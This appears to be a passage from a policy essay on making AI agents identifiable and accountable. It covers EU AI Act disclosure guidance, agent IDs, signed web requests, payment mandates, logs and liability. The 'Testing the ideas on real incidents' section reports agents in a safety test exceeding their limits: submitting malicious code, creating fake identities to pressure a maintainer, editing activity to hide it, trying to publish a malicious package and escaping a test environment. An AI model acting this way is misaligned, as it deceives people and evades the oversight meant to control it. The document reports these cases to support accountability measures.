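These American laws mostly protect customers from a company's bot. The flour merchant has the opposite problem, because the bot belongs to the customer.

### How the EU guidelines treat agents

The AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding rules on agents when it proposed amendments to the Act, but covered agents in its guidelines instead. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting. The article mentions only the first, so the second is the Commission's non-binding interpretation.

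Because providers often can't know in advance whether their agent will contact a person, the Commission asks them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture, so that it happens whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Conventus Law, writing about the draft, saw this as a considerable expansion for agents that browse, schedule or contact people without a fixed human counterpart.

The flour email should therefore say that an AI agent sent it for the restaurant. That answers the merchant's first question and gives an answer to the second that a fraudster could fake. The Commission suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible, for example with electronic credentials from the EU's Digital Identity Wallets.

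If the agent instead orders by filling in a form on the merchant's website, the provider has nothing to mark, because the guidelines treat the agent's clicks and web requests as actions, not synthetic content. If the merchant uses an agent to take orders, messages between the two agents need neither a mark nor a notice, as long as no person is meant to see them.

This exclusion makes sense in a rule meant to stop AI from deceiving people. But the merchant delivers 400 kg of flour in all three cases, and only the fully automated order has no sales clerk who might wonder why a small restaurant wants so much. Article 50 requires less of companies as they automate more of a transaction, so the merchant's protection has to come from elsewhere.

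*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that 21 had no documented default of telling people they were dealing with AI. Companies selling agents to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. The survey predates the EU disclosure duty, so practice may have improved since.

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Two customers may use the same model while only one of their agents is malfunctioning, so the model's name wouldn't identify the faulty agent. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the company running the agent, its safety documents and any earlier incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance history.

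In one of their examples, a fraudster tells an agent to phone victims, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps on different companies' systems. If the telephone company requires an ID from each caller, and each ID names the agent that created that caller, police can trace one complaint to the original agent and its user, with a warrant if necessary. The researchers concede that police could probably find the same person through internet addresses, but more slowly.

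Anyone relying on an AI agent's ID must check that nobody altered it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it and wasn't copied from another. Digital signatures can do much of this, but they don't remove the need to trust the issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites and often didn't carry out the checks it claimed. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

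The same paper describes *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. It works like a car's licence plate, which everyone can see but only some authorities can trace to the owner.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes identifiers that work inside one organisation's systems from those that work anywhere on the internet. The merchant needs the second kind, and no such system seems to be in wide use. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the 2025 index published even a stable name and internet addresses that a website could use to recognise them.

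### Signed web requests

The most developed technical scheme is for web traffic, where any program can claim to be a well-known agent by copying its name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signatures that are much harder to fake. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies, and Major works at Google. Their text is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

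The method has three steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The website can then recognise the same operator next time and limit or block it. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign, whether anyone authorised the request, or who is behind the address. The draft doesn't cover delegation, and an operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

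The signature is also a poor record of an order. It must cover the website's name or the full address of the page, but it doesn't have to cover the contents of the request, so the quantity on an order form might be unsigned. The agent can also sign a hash of the contents, but the draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

Adoption of request signing is at an early stage. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the 2025 index that signed its requests. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, reports that some other cloud-based agents were doing so by August 2026.

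A signature from a service with many customers doesn't identify any one of them, so a website that wants to stop one abusive customer may have to block the whole service. Cloudflare's "Hashed User ID" addresses this by letting a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

### Proof of permission

Payment companies have made the most progress on the third question, whether the customer permitted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passwordless login, says one mandate covers what to buy and another covers how to pay.

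Each mandate starts *open*, with the user's limits, and becomes *closed* when it authorises a particular basket at a particular price. Suppose flour costs €1.30 a kilogram and the chef signs an open mandate for up to €80 of bread flour, valid until Friday. An order for 40 kg costs €52 and passes the check. An order for 400 kg costs €520 and fails it before the flour is shipped, even if no one has noticed the agent's mistake.

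Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, turns the permission into evidence others can check. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often one on their phone, and shows each party only the details it needs. The merchant might see the basket but not the restaurant's whole budget.

Mandates catch only mistakes that break a limit. If the agent buys 40 kg of the wrong flour for €52, the mandate may show that the restaurant allowed the purchase. Mandates also don't help with an emailed order on account unless both businesses adopt some version of them. A FIDO Alliance working group is still reviewing and developing both contributions, and in July 2026 the software company Lumar's *AP2* documentation page described adoption as "early pilots".

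### Logs

A log of the agent's actions could record the restaurant's instructions, the stock figures the agent read and what it sent. In the flour case, the log would help establish whether the stock list was wrong or the agent misread it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues propose *oversight layers*, which pause an agent before a risky action, ask a person and record the answer. Loosemore also wants the business that receives an agent's request to send the customer a receipt, which the customer can use to challenge what the agent did. The receipt would give each side its own record. Without one, the log of the agent's actions normally stays with the agent's user or provider, so the business can't read it and has to trust that nobody has changed it.

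No common format exists yet for recording what an agent does and who delegated the task. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a recent IETF meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on tracing both. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and an agent that orders flour is not normally high-risk.

### Who pays?

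An agent isn't a legal person, so someone else is legally responsible for its mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The restaurant therefore can't get out of the order merely because a machine placed it. The restaurant might have a defence if the merchant knew that 400 kg was a mistake, because courts are often reluctant to let a business exploit an obvious error.

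In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. An "AI-generated" label would not have changed the outcome, because the dispute was about who was responsible for the advice. An identifier would not have helped either, because the chatbot was on the airline's own site. The customer's screenshot provided a record of the conversation, as a log would have.

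The restaurant might then try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, but software contracts often limit such claims. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Individuals can claim compensation under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but the rules wouldn't cover the restaurant's loss from buying too much flour.

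### Testing the ideas on real incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented a much more serious case in July 2026. It gave agents a simulated network to attack, with internet access turned on and the AI companies' filters against cyber misuse turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

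In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

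A content label would probably have achieved little. The code was outside the EU's marking duty, and the comments may have been too short for a reliable watermark. Even a clear result would have shown only that a contributor used AI, as many honest programmers do. A notice that the supposed people supporting the code were AI would have been far more useful, but this agent was hiding that.

An identifier could have exposed the scheme if GitHub had required one for every account. It would have linked all the fake supporters to one agent, and the maintainer would have known whom to contact. A voluntary identifier wouldn't have helped, because the agent had good reason not to present it.

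AISI used its records of the runs to reconstruct what happened and look for similar behaviour elsewhere. The records didn't prevent anything, because nobody was watching the agents live. Staff noticed only when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they then stopped the tests within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

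The incident also shows why disclosure shouldn't depend on the model's judgment. In a technical report quoted by Willison, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. Anthropic investigated several incidents in cybersecurity tests and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that mistakes a real maintainer for part of a simulation may not disclose that it is an AI. Software that adds the notice to every outgoing message would avoid this problem, which supports the Commission's advice to build disclosure into the architecture.

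In another incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 made a sustained effort to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main source of Python packages. Developers' tools often download these packages automatically, so no one might have read a label. If the account had been linked to the company responsible for the agent, PyPI could have contacted that company and checked its other uploads.

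None of these tools would prevent a break-in, because an intruder that exploits a software flaw can bypass identity checks. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Logs on both sides would still help establish what an intruder had reached.

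### Objections

Identifiers could expose the people behind agents. A long-lived ID works like a tracking cookie, so businesses could piece together what someone reads, buys and asks about. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk of harassment. They respond that an agent can be linked to a person without making the link public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal claim, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

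That reply is incomplete, because hackers can steal an intermediary's records and governments can demand them. Limiting where IDs are compulsory is safer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. A supplier normally needs to know who its customer is anyway. Posting an unsigned political comment with an agent's help is closer to Margaret McIntyre's leafleting, and a compulsory ID there would raise the same free speech problem.

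Another objection is that dishonest agents won't register, and honest ones may be penalized for it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five websites refused agents that declared themselves as AI. Most of these refusals were not disclosed in any published policy. Most also stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser, which gives agents a reason to hide that they are AI.

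Websites could reduce that incentive by giving identified agents faster or fuller access. They also need protection that works when an agent declares nothing. Loosemore notes that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer, and recommends controls on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo the result. These controls would catch the flour order whoever sent it. A merchant can also refuse a large order from an unidentified sender, but a reader can't undo having read an unmarked article.

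Cost is a fair complaint, particularly for small firms. Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all of the 14 problems it associates with agents, though it has an interest in the argument because it sells services to websites. Under the IETF draft, a company that already handles a website's incoming traffic can check signatures for it. A small merchant might do better to have someone phone the customer when an order is ten times the usual size.

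The most difficult objection is that a few large companies could decide which agents may use the web. The cloaking study attributes the refusals to a handful of intermediaries acting on names they can't verify. Employees of Cloudflare and Google are also writing the signature standard. Any operator can publish a key on its own domain without permission from either company, but a website could still choose to accept only a short list of well-known operators and block a new agent with a valid signature. Public credentials such as the EU's wallets might help, because a small firm could prove who it is without an account at a large platform.

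Even with a perfect identity system, a website's operator wouldn't know whether to accept a request. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. For example, a merchant may correctly identify a restaurant's agent and still deliver ten times too much flour if the order is wrong.

### Using labels and accountability together

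Labels and agent accountability mostly protect different people. Someone reading an AI-written article about a drought doesn't need a signed mandate, and two agents settling an invoice don't need to label their messages. Both matter when an agent writes to a person who will act on the message. The label "Sent by an AI agent" might prompt the sales clerk to question the 400 kg, and a check against the mandate would catch the error even if the clerk was too busy to question it.

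One signed message could disclose that it comes from an AI, name the restaurant and state the agent's spending limit. The clerk would read the visible part, and the merchant's software could check the rest. Content Credentials in a file can already point to an agent's ID, but a two-line email is too short for a text watermark to carry one.

Watermarks are more useful when an agent conceals itself. Twenty 40-token comments from apparently unrelated accounts are each too short to test, but together they make 800 tokens. If a platform could test them together with the right detector, a positive result would suggest that one company's model had written many of them. This wouldn't prove that one agent ran the accounts, since twenty honest people might use the same chatbot, but investigators would have a reason to compare the accounts' logs.
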